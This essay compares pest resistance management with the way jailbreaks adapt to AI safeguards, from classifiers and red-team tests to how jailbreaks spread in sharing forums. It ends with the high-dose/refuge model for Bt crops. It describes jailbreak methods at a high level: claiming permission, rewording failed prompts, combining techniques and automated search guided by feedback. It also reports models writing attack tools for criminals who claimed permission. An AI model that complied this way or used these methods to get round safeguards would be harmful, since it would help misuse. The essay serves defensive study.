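# Pest resistance management and the adaptation of jailbreaks to AI safeguards

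## Pesticide resistance, AI safeguards and the comparison between them

Pesticide resistance is a heritable change in a pest population that lets it survive a poison that used to kill it. A. L. Melander documented the first case in insects in 1914, and researchers had recorded eleven more by 1946. Houseflies were surviving DDT by 1947, although many people had hoped that the problem was over when DDT and other organic insecticides came into use. Since then, resistance to each new class of insecticide has appeared within two to twenty years of its introduction, and over 500 pest species now withstand at least one pesticide.

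Farmers, seed companies and regulators responded with resistance management, a set of practices for using a poison so that pests adapt to it more slowly. It has three main strategies. Growers can combine a high dose of toxin with refuges, which are host plants without the toxin where susceptible pests survive. They can also rotate different controls, or grow crops that contain several toxins in each plant.

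Companies that offer AI systems to the public seem to face a similar problem. They add safeguards to stop the systems from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon. Some users find ways of asking, known as jailbreaks, that get past the safeguards. The companies block these jailbreaks, and new ones appear. If jailbreaks adapt to safeguards much as pests adapt to pesticides, companies can draw on decades of theory and field results from farming to slow the process, but the same strategies could waste effort or even do harm if jailbreaks adapt differently.

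### How resistance evolves

Selection needs variation, inheritance and a difference in survival. Insects of the same species differ in their genes, pass those genes to their offspring and survive spraying partly according to which genes they carry. Most insects without a protective gene die and the survivors parent the next generation, so a population can become resistant without any insect learning from the poison. *Biological lessons for strategic resistance management* (Blumstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) defines biological resistance as a heritable property that reduces or eliminates the harm an agent does to an organism. A resistant insect may avoid the poison, store it away from vulnerable tissue, destroy it or make it inert.

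*Resolving resistance adaptations* (Nogueira Alves, Elgar and Wedell, 2026) argues that resistance usually begins with genes that insects already have for breaking down natural toxins, which selection turns to a new use. The paper calls it a misconception that resistance usually begins with a new mutation. For example, resistance to malathion existed in wild Australian sheep blowflies before anyone used the insecticide in the 1950s, and human activity only made the rare variant common.

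A hypothetical example shows how quickly resistance can spread. In a population of one million insects, 1,000 are resistant to a spray that kills 99% of susceptible insects but only 10% of resistant ones. After one spraying, 9,990 susceptible and 900 resistant insects survive, so the resistant share rises from 0.1% to about 8%. If the population regrows in those proportions and the farmer sprays again, the share reaches 89%. Selection pressure, meaning how much better resistant variants do than susceptible ones while a control is in use, is very high here because resistant insects survive 90 times as often. Heavy reliance on one toxin exposes more of the population to that pressure over more generations. Pests with short generations and many offspring adapt fastest.

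Most insect pests carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so they don't pass on resistance whole, as the example assumes. If s is the ordinary version of a gene and r the resistant one, an insect can be ss, rs or rr. If r makes up one in a thousand of all copies and the insects mate at random, about two insects in a thousand are rs (2 × 0.001 × 0.999) and only one in a million is rr (0.001 × 0.001). While r is rare, nearly every copy is in an rs insect, so whether those insects survive and reproduce largely determines how fast resistance evolves. Dominance is the degree of protection that a single copy gives, and the high-dose strategy depends on it.

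### Bt crops

Much of what biologists know about managing resistance in the field comes from Bt crops. Bt stands for *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium whose proteins kill certain insects that eat them, by damaging the insects' guts. Growers had long sprayed preparations of the bacterium on their fields. In the 1990s, seed companies began to sell maize and cotton carrying the bacterium's genes for these proteins, so the plants make the insecticide in their own tissues.

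A spray breaks down after a time, whereas a Bt plant makes its protein all season, exposing successive generations of caterpillars to it. Biologists had reason to worry about resistance, because the diamondback moth, a pest of cabbages, had evolved resistance to Bt in Hawaii, Japan and Tennessee about three years after heavy use began. Nogueira Alves and colleagues judge that insecticidal crops, like many other strategies, work only for a short time before pests adapt. However, their source for this dates from 1998, when farmers had been planting Bt crops for about two years, and a much longer record is now available.

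### Safeguards and jailbreaks

An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists seventeen kinds of technical safeguard. These range from filtering dangerous material out of training data to monitoring users so that a company can cut off those who misuse its system. Someone who types a harmful request into a chatbot will mostly encounter refusal training and classifiers.

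In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, including disguised ones, and adjust the model's parameters until it declines them. The model may still contain the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, and the protection depends on how well the model generalises from the training examples to requests unlike them.

A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless so that the harmful ones can be blocked. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe such a system from the AI company Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution" setting out which categories of content are harmful and which are permissible, and used it to generate large amounts of synthetic training data. They trained one classifier on these data to screen the user's input and another to screen the answer as the model produces it. Because both classifiers are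 separate from the model, engineers can retrain or replace them without changing it.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system required 23.7% more compute and led to a 0.38% rise in refusals of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reduced refusals on real traffic to 0.05% and used much less compute. Extra compute and mistaken refusals both burden ordinary users, which limits how strict a safeguard can be.

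Cunningham and colleagues define jailbreaks as prompting strategies that aim to get around safeguards and extract harmful information. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Developers worry more about these than about tricks that yield a single answer. Universal jailbreaks can be hard to find. Red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, spent over 1,700 hours on the successor system, and none found a jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all eight test questions.

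Elsewhere, attackers have had an easier time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers fix failures only after an attack, because they need specific examples to train against. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) adds that attackers need less effort than defenders. Bloggers have been able to maintain up-to-date collections of working jailbreaks, while defences take substantial effort to build and generalise poorly to other types of attack. The success rate of attacks has since been falling, according to the 2026 report, but remains relatively high.

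### What corresponds to what

The comparison pairs the parts of the two systems as follows.

| In the field | With AI systems |
|---|---|
| Toxin or other control | Safeguard |
| Pests | People and programs seeking harmful help |
| Resistance gene | Jailbreak technique |
| Inheritance | Copying or adapting a technique |
| Crop damage | Harmful help obtained |

The analogy between killing a pest and blocking a request is loose. A spray that kills a susceptible moth removes its genes from the population, but an attacker whose request is blocked can try something else a minute later, unless the company also closes the account. Selection in the AI case therefore acts mainly on techniques, which people drop when they fail and pass on when they work.

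Attackers also choose their targets. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, using a toolkit built largely from public techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost on average about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another. Some malaria mosquitoes made a somewhat similar shift when they evolved a preference for resting outdoors, away from sprayed walls, but this took generations of selection, while an attacker can switch models in an afternoon.

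Jailbreak techniques spread by copying and can reach anyone who reads the right forum, whereas a moth gets its genes only from its two parents. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, code repositories, social media and chat servers. They adapted the techniques first, because companies patch exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism still works in a new prompt. The closest equivalent of a gene is therefore the mechanism, not the wording. Copying also has no obvious equivalent of the rs insect, which inherits the resistance gene from only one parent, because an attacker does not receive half a technique from each of two parents. The theory behind high doses and refuges depends heavily on these insects.

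A deeper doubt about the comparison is that attackers can plan ahead, whereas mutation is blind. In *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021), Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues point out that attackers can test many strategies in private and launch only the best. Their example is the SolarWinds operation, in which intruders hid code in a routine software update that the company's customers then installed. The code waited two weeks before acting. They argue that a series of mutations could hardly have produced an attack with so many coordinated stages. They also warn against overstating the difference, since engineers, like evolution, mostly tinker with existing parts.

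The FAR.AI test gives a rough idea of how much foresight helps attackers. Of 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that experts assembled from the same pool of techniques, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, or about 12 and 26 times as many per attempt. The two methods had similar patterns of success, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairings of these two models with five domains. On this evidence, planning speeds up the search but doesn't change where it succeeds. The test could have shown little else, though, because the experts worked with ready-made techniques, and Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses.

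Crop damage is also a doubtful match for the harm caused by AI misuse. A farmer can lose a few per cent of a harvest and stay in business. Some AI misuse does similarly limited harm, but some, such as help with a biological weapon, could be catastrophic the first time it succeeds. A strategy that accepts a little damage now to slow adaptation may be suitable for the first kind of misuse but indefensible for the second.

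### Earlier borrowings from biology

Security specialists have drawn on biology before, mostly on immune systems and diversity. In *The Evolution of Security* (2007), Daniel Geer asked whether an organisation is safer when its computers are all alike or all different. Identical machines are easier to manage, but one attack can bring them all down. Geer used the honeybee as a model. A queen mates with about twelve males, at some risk of never returning to the hive, and so produces workers of mixed parentage. In an experiment that Geer cites, such colonies were as likely to catch a disease as colonies with a single father, but more of their workers survived it. Geer mentions crop rotation only once, as a way for farmers to manage risk. His argument is about how far a single attack spreads, and he says little about how quickly attackers learn.

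Schrom and colleagues compare computer security with the immune system, a comparison that researchers have already applied in practice. Before 1996, intrusion detection programs checked activity against a list of known attacks. That year, researchers introduced a system modelled on immunity, which learned a computer's normal behaviour and reacted to anything unfamiliar. Its weakness was false alarms, which correspond to autoimmune disease.

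The fullest proposal of this kind for AI is "safe-by-coevolution", which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *R²AI* and restated in a 2026 position paper, *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*. An AI system starts within a verified safety margin, undergoes simulated attacks, and takes each upgrade only if it stays inside the margin. If it leaves the margin, its developers halt it and rebuild from a new verified checkpoint. Sun and colleagues limit the analogy with immunity, because biological systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas advanced AI must avoid even one irreversible failure. Geer had argued that the optimal number of security failures is greater than zero, because preventing the last few costs more than it saves. The two positions are compatible only if they concern failures of different sizes.

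The word "resistance" can mislead here because Sun and colleagues use it for a desirable property of the defended system, while in farming it is a trait of the pest that farmers want to prevent.

Immune-inspired defences aim to recognise and beat each new attack. Resistance management has the more modest aim of prolonging pests' susceptibility, which it treats as a resource that every use of a toxin depletes. This can mean deliberately letting some susceptible pests live. Blumstein and colleagues describe the same idea in cancer treatment, where "adaptive therapy" shrinks a tumour and then stops, so that susceptible cells survive and keep resistant ones from taking over. They also apply resistance management strategies to human behaviour, suggesting, for instance, that using several measures at once may work better against vaccine hesitancy than any single one. They offer these ideas as hypotheses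 to test, and caution that biological resistance involves no cognition, whereas people reason.

Searches found no published test of the farming strategies against jailbreaks. The nearest work trains attack and defence against each other. *DARWIN* (2026) maintains a growing pool of attack strategies, removes redundant ones, and trains an external guardrail against the pool without changing the guarded model. Its purpose is to strengthen the guardrail, whereas a test of the farming strategies would need to measure how long a safeguard holds before working jailbreaks become common, with and without the strategy.

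## How jailbreak techniques vary, spread and are selected

Resistance management slows adaptation in a population by reducing selection pressure or the number of generations exposed to it. The same approach could work on jailbreaks only if techniques varied, passed from user to user, and spread or disappeared according to how well they got past safeguards. An attacker who works out why one attempt failed and invents a method that succeeds can adapt without anyone copying a technique or any weaker technique dying out. Whether the approach could work therefore depends largely on how many attackers invent techniques, how many copy them, and whether the inventions reach the copiers.

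### Copiers, designers and search programs

Casual users mostly copy a jailbreak from someone else or try the first thing that comes to mind. Skilled people design new ones. Programs search for jailbreaks, usually by generating many candidates, testing each on a model and building on those that come closest to working.

The best recent evidence on what attackers do outside the laboratory is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's security research arm. Its researchers collected the prompt logs that AI tools leave on the computers where they are used. The logs came from people who were writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns or hunting for vulnerabilities. Most of these attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

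One attacker was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, apparently without understanding much programming. The model asked about the purpose, accepted the answer and wrote the basic tool. It objected strongly only later, when the conversation suggested that the person already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model completed the task.

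These attackers were under very little selection pressure. If a bare claim of permission works, a more elaborate technique has no advantage that would make it spread. The sample leans towards careless people, though, because Talos relied on attackers' mistakes to obtain the logs. It also comes entirely from computer security and online crime, where honest professionals often make the same requests as criminals. Some companies apply much stronger safeguards to requests about biological weapons.

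*Do Anything Now* (2023) provides an older and larger record of people who share jailbreaks. It draws on 15,140 prompts, the texts that users give a model, from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets. People posted these prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 and labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The data leave out people who used jailbreaks without posting any, so persistent designers were probably an even smaller share of all jailbreak users than 28 in 803.

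Skilled attackers may still account for much of the danger. Talos found that what attackers got out of AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices ended up with crude tools they could not improve, while experts built highly effective systems for breaking into networks.

### Variation

Jailbreaks vary greatly in wording but less in their underlying ideas. *Do Anything Now* grouped the 1,405 texts by similarity into 131 families, 91% of which had fewer than nine members. In the FAR.AI test of July 2026, Timm and colleagues reduced the techniques they had collected to 67 building blocks, which allowed more than 100 million combinations even with restrictions on which blocks could go together. Recombining existing parts therefore produces far more variety than anyone could test, much as sexual reproduction produces variety by shuffling the genes a population already has.

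Unlike insects, which cannot choose which genes they combine, people can choose which jailbreak techniques to combine. The experts in the FAR.AI test concentrated on a small set of blocks, each of which raised the success rate, while random combinations included many blocks that had no effect or made the jailbreak less effective. The experts' jailbreaks also worked more often in at least three of the five domains tested, although nobody had tuned them to a particular domain or model. The experts therefore found working combinations faster, and the ones they found were more widely useful.

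Some changes in jailbreaks may not be improvements. The average jailbreak in the 2023 collection was about one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Yet the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant. People may have added text because they believed it helped, or copied useless passages along with useful ones. Genes can likewise become common because they lie close to a beneficial gene on the same chromosome. However, the researchers measured success on the March 2023 version, so the extra length could still have helped against later ones.

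Nobody sets how fast insects mutate, but anyone who can pay for computing time can make a program produce candidate jailbreaks faster. Defenders also run such programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a safety document for that model, the company spent over 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, adds countermeasures and tests again. Some variants therefore face a countermeasure before any real attacker has used them.

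### Inheritance

The posting dates in *Do Anything Now* show descent with modification among families of jailbreak prompts. The earliest family first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. On average, families with more than nine members spread to seven sources through 24 accounts over 208 days, while small families reached two sources through two accounts and lasted 42 days. The researchers suggest that users share and vary a jailbreak once it proves effective, and that jailbreaks that fail to spread soon disappear.

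Copying can also be slow because users keep a jailbreak secret, which has no counterpart in insects. Users of one jailbreak family explicitly asked one another not to post it in public, to avoid detection. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. On average, a family appeared on websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

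Someone whose jailbreak half works can repair it and post the improved version the same evening. A moth that survives a spray, by contrast, passes on only the genes it was born with. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after the naturalist who proposed it before Darwin. The accounts that spent months refining their jailbreaks worked this way, using the lessons of earlier versions in each new one. This produces improvements much faster than relying on chance copying errors.

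A search program has a stricter form of inheritance, because each round starts from the best candidates from the previous round. But nothing is passed on after the run ends unless the program's owner keeps or publishes the result.

Similar techniques don't always share an ancestor. Many of the people in the Talos logs probably thought of claiming permission on their own rather than learning it from a forum. Preventing people from copying an idea that obvious would achieve little.

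### Selection

A change to ChatGPT in late 2023 shows selection unusually clearly. *Do Anything Now* tested jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using 55 prompts from the largest families and 129 from smaller ones.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success, large families | Average success, smaller families |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 16.2% |

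The November version refused to do even simple sums when the question came with one of the failed jailbreaks, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves. Three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

A simple model shows how fast such survivors could take over if people passed on techniques in proportion to how often they work and nobody invented new ones. The three survivors make up about 2% of the 129 prompts and succeed about 80% of the time, against roughly 15% for the others. Their share would rise to 11% after one round of copying, 41% after two and 79% after three. The three prompts may have been circulating before the safeguard existed, as malathion resistance was present in blowflies before anyone sprayed malathion. But the collection ran until December 2023, so someone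 could also have written them in response to the new version.

When the researchers had software reword failed jailbreaks from the old families, average success rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. It typically took seven to ten rewordings to outperform the original. The safeguard had evidently acted partly on wording, and a user who didn't know how it worked could regain some of the lost success by trial and error.

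The model's assumption that people copy what works is only partly true. On the March version, prompts from the largest families succeeded only four percentage points more often than those from small families, although 27% of prompts from large families worked more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from small ones. Most jailbreaks worked well against the safeguards of early 2023, so effectiveness gave a technique little advantage over others, and a memorable character or an early start may have mattered as much.

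Attackers also misjudge whether a jailbreak has worked. In June 2026 Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. Even a real jailbreak can lower the quality of the answer, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Unlike an insect, which dies if it misjudges a poison, a useless technique can keep spreading because people believe it works.

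Since then, the best-defended companies have made fixed techniques much harder to use successfully. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so an old method should not start working again unnoticed. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested those two models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request failed almost completely, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

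Timm and colleagues report that the number of universal jailbreaks experts found for biology fell from ten to zero between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. A technique that stops working in one domain can therefore still work in another on the same model.

### How fast the mix of jailbreaks changes

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how this turnover affects a safeguard that isn't updated. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023, trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data, and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

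Next they retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, treating every label as correct. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of benign queries both with and without retraining. Over the whole period, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

The method works only if this week's jailbreaks look enough like last week's for the old detector to recognise them. Its success is therefore evidence that jailbreaks change gradually, as one would expect when people copy and modify them. The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers supplied labels for one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% caught by a detector with no retraining. With monthly instead of weekly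 updates, the figure fell to 96.7%.

The data are partly artificial, which weakens the case for gradual evolution. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from a simulation based on 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten of these texts at random and later paired each with a different harmful request. Half the time the odds of drawing a text depended on its total votes, to represent novices, and half the time on how fast it was gaining votes, to represent experienced users. Piet and colleagues thus assumed that popular jailbreaks get copied, so the simulation cannot be evidence that they do. Each text appears about 40 times on average, which probably makes the detector's task easier than with real traffic. The remaining 900 jailbreaks are real posts, mainly from the collection behind *Do Anything Now*,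 which the team relabelled by hand.

The attacks are also old, written by humans and confined to a single message. Most importantly, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were responding to ChatGPT's own safeguards. An equivalent farm study would measure background change in a pest population in fields where nobody uses the toxin in question. The same detector would probably lose its effectiveness faster in real use.

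A detector that learns from resemblance can follow a family of jailbreaks as it changes, but a further test suggests that it misses most attacks unrelated to those it has seen. The team tried the self-trained detector on two types of automated attack that were absent from its training data. Of the attempts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second method, which the team calls active monitoring, separates a suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it and checks whether the jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. This method doesn't rely on what a prompt looks like. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, although it did worse than the self-trained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks.

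### Invention after a failure

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides something close to direct evidence of attackers deliberately inventing jailbreaks. The red team at the Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method to the older model, and it worked on 98% of requests. Jailbreaking the newer model took more than seven hours and required a new method, which worked on 89%.

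The team could break the older model by copying existing jailbreak techniques, but had to invent new ones for the newer model, which took a little more than a working day. The same attackers adapted, without a new generation having to replace them. To do the same, an insect would have to survive one spraying, study the poison and design an enzyme against it before the next.

The delay still matters. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop most casual users until someone publishes the attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The fortyfold increase comes from comparing only two models and depends on the skills of one team.

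The Institute's other comparisons suggest that the developer's effort matters most. Breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Two recent models from different companies took 30 minutes and 5 hours to break for the same kind of request. General ability was only weakly related to robustness. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in robustness to targeted investment, for instance in separate classifiers, and adds that his team had still broken every model it tested.

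The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a universal jailbreak that the Institute developed in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the later GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against the tested techniques, but weaker evidence of how long someone would need to find a technique outside the tests.

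Humans and programs now often work together to find jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the lab's red team, after a system refused a request, used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts until the system complied. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

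Searching without feedback appears to be much less effective than searching with it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its test, estimates that an attacker combining the test's building blocks at random would probably have to spend over $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if any of the combinations is one. Attackers who adjust to a model's answers learn from every refusal, whereas surviving insects learn nothing from those that die.

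### Where evolution ends and learning begins

Search programs work most like evolution, because they produce variants, keep the best and build the next round from them. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes evolving a population of jailbreaks against a population of guardrails. Each jailbreak would face every guardrail, because one that evolves against a single guardrail may fail against the rest. The paper reports no experiments, but it shows that the vocabulary of evolution applies easily to automated search.

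A search program is nevertheless a poor analogy for a pest population. The whole search can run on one attacker's computers, with as many candidates and generations as the attacker's computing budget allows. In farming, susceptible insects from a refuge can mate with survivors from the treated fields, which slows the spread of resistance. A search program does not have to mix its best candidates with failed ones, so having many other users of the same model who never encounter a safeguard does not slow it in the same way.

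Skilled jailbreak designers rely partly on trial and error, but they can also see why an attempt failed and correct it on purpose. How soon they succeed depends on their skill, their effort and what they can find out about the safeguard. It does not depend on the existing frequency of resistant techniques, which resistance management tries to keep low.

The spread of techniques among casual users does resemble evolution. These users copy techniques with small changes, drop many that fail and rarely understand why one works. In 2023 a technique took weeks or months to spread, long enough for a safeguard to change. If the farming strategies can slow anything, they can slow this spread from the few people who invent techniques to the many who copy them. That would help against fraud or crude malware, where the damage grows with the number of users. It would do little against a biological attack,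 for which a single inventor with a private jailbreak may be enough.

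## Why a high dose and a refuge should delay resistance

The high-dose/refuge strategy pairs a crop that makes a very large amount of toxin with nearby plants that make none. US regulators have relied on it for Bt crops since the 1990s. The strategy depends on insects having two parents, so anyone applying it to AI safeguards needs to know which steps require mating.

### The argument and its origins

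Resistance genes are rare when farmers first plant a Bt crop, so nearly every copy is in an rs insect. The crop contains enough toxin to kill rs insects as well as ss ones, leaving only the very few rr insects alive. The refuge produces large numbers of ss adults, so an rr survivor almost always mates with an ss insect, and all their offspring are rs. Offspring that hatch on the crop die, which removes their resistance genes from the population. Those that hatch in the refuge can live, but they survive no better than ss insects, so the gene does not become more common there.

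A high dose fails without a refuge. Ringland and George (2010), in *Analysis of sustainable pest control using a pesticide and a screened refuge*, describe a population in which one gene copy in a thousand is resistant. A strong toxin applied everywhere cuts the population to a millionth of its size, but the survivors all carry two resistant copies (rr) and can mate only with each other. Unless chance wipes them out, the population recovers and is fully resistant.

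Besides supplying mates, a refuge reduces selection pressure. In *Sustaining the Efficacy of Bt Toxins*, the entomologist Fred Gould gives the example of a crop on which ss insects do only 1% as well as rr insects. If a tenth of the plants contain no toxin and all insects do equally well on them, the average for ss insects rises to 10.9% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1). The advantage of rr insects then falls from a hundredfold to about ninefold.

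The idea is older than Bt crops. Population geneticists had known since the 1930s that a favoured gene can be stopped from spreading if individuals keep arriving from a place without selection, and Comins analysed this effect for pesticides in 1977. Georghiou and Taylor (1986), in *Factors Influencing the Evolution of Resistance*, restate two proposals they made in the late 1970s. A large enough dose can make resistance recessive, meaning that one copy of the gene gives no protection, and farmers can create refuges by deliberately leaving part of a pest population untreated.

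Georghiou and Taylor drew some of their evidence from houseflies. The most resistant flies in California lived in poultry houses whose screens, meant to keep flies out, also kept out susceptible mates. In an experiment they cite, flies became very resistant within three weeks of a single application of a long-lasting insecticide that reached virtually all of them. Resistance did not build up with a closely related insecticide that killed only the adults it hit directly, even when researchers sprayed it every two weeks. Flies that were not yet adults escaped it and later joined the breeding population.

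Bt sprays also left most pests unexposed, because they lost nearly all their toxicity within two days. Gould calls these unexposed insects an "evolutionary buffer". Bt plants could almost eliminate this buffer, and planting a refuge restores part of it.

### What counts as a high dose

In 1998, scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined a high dose as 25 times the concentration needed to kill susceptible larvae. According to Gould, they chose this figure because genetic studies had found that rs insects could not survive it. EPA's *Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2001) adopts the definition and lists five tests for a high dose, of which a crop must pass at least two.

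Because rs insects are rare, the tests estimate their death rate indirectly. One checks whether the crop kills at least 95% of older larvae that tolerate about 25 times as much toxin as newly hatched ones. Another surveys large numbers of plants in the field to confirm that the crop kills at least 99.9% of susceptible pests, which the advisers took as assurance that 95% of rs insects would die too.

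Some researchers wanted a 50-fold standard because insects with one copy of certain known resistance genes might survive a 25-fold dose. In 2000, a second panel kept the 25-fold definition but called it imprecise and provisional.

A dose that is high for one species can be far too low for another. Bt cotton of the 1990s met the high-dose standard for the tobacco budworm, but at least 20% of cotton bollworm larvae survived on it. The EPA later told its advisers that most Bt traits fall short of a high dose for most caterpillar pests other than stalk borers, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Bt Battle Strategy* (2019).

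### The one-gene model

A model with a single gene shows how long the strategy should work. Let ρ be the refuge's share of all the plants that the pest can eat, and h the share of rs insects that survive on the crop. Assume that every insect survives in the refuge, and that on the crop every rr insect survives and every ss insect dies. If females lay their eggs on both kinds of plant without preference, the average survival of each type is:

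| Type | Average survival |
|---|---|
| ss | ρ |
| rs | ρ + (1 − ρ)h |
| rr | 1 |

Let q be the share of all gene copies that are resistant. With random mating, a fraction q² of the offspring are rr, 2q(1 − q) are rs and (1 − q)² are ss. Multiplying each fraction by its survival and counting the resistant copies among the survivors gives the share in the next generation, q′. If w stands for the survival of rs insects, then:

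q′ = [q² + q(1 − q)w] / [q² + 2q(1 − q)w + (1 − q)²ρ]

While the gene is rare, rr insects are too few to matter, so the gene's spread depends on how well rs insects do compared with ss insects. Each generation, the gene's share grows by a factor of w/ρ, which equals 1 + h(1 − ρ)/ρ. With a 20% refuge, this factor is 1 + 4h.

For example, take a million offspring when one gene copy in a thousand is resistant. About 998,001 are ss, 1,998 are rs and one is rr. If no rs insect survives on the crop, the survivors are about 199,600 ss, 400 rs and one rr, and the resistant share rises from 0.1% to only 0.1004%. If every rs insect survives, there are 1,998 of them among the survivors, and the share jumps to 0.496%. Repeating the calculation generation by generation gives these results for a 20% refuge:

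| Survival of rs insects on the crop (h) | Growth factor while the gene is rare | Resistant share after 5 generations | Generations until the share passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.102% | 258 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 48% | 6 |

For a pest with three generations a year, these times come to about 86 years, eight years and two years.

In the slowest case, the resistance gene's share takes about 126 generations to double and 228 to reach 1%. It then takes only 30 more to pass 50%, because rr insects become common enough to mate with each other. The EPA's advisers suggested that a refuge produce 500 susceptible adults for every resistant one from the crop. In this example, the ratio starts at about 250,000 to one and falls to 500 to one when the gene's share reaches about 2.2%, roughly 15 generations before that share passes 50%.

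A refuge's effectiveness depends on how many susceptible insects it produces, not how much land it covers. Early rules for Bt cotton let farmers spray a 20% refuge with other insecticides, on the assumption that this would kill about 80% of the insects there. Such a refuge produces only as many susceptible moths as an unsprayed 4% refuge. In the model, with h at 0.05, the frequency of the resistance gene would double each generation instead of growing by a fifth.

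### When one copy gives some protection

Raising h from 0 to 0.05 removes nine-tenths of the delay, and 5% is exactly the survival rate that the EPA's tests allow for rs insects. In the example, about 80 of the 1,998 rs insects would survive on the crop, compared with about one rr insect. Even slight protection from one copy therefore contributes far more to the spread of resistance than full protection from two copies.

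Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high‐dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, use a similar model to derive a general rule that resistance evolves much faster once the survival of rs insects exceeds the starting frequency of the resistance gene. They argue that the definition of a high dose should therefore depend on how rare resistance is. In their model, if 5% of rs insects survive and fitness costs are moderate, farmers would typically need a refuge of more than 25% to keep the gene's share below 10% for about 40 generations. A 5% refuge would achieve the same only if rs survival stayed below about 0.7%.

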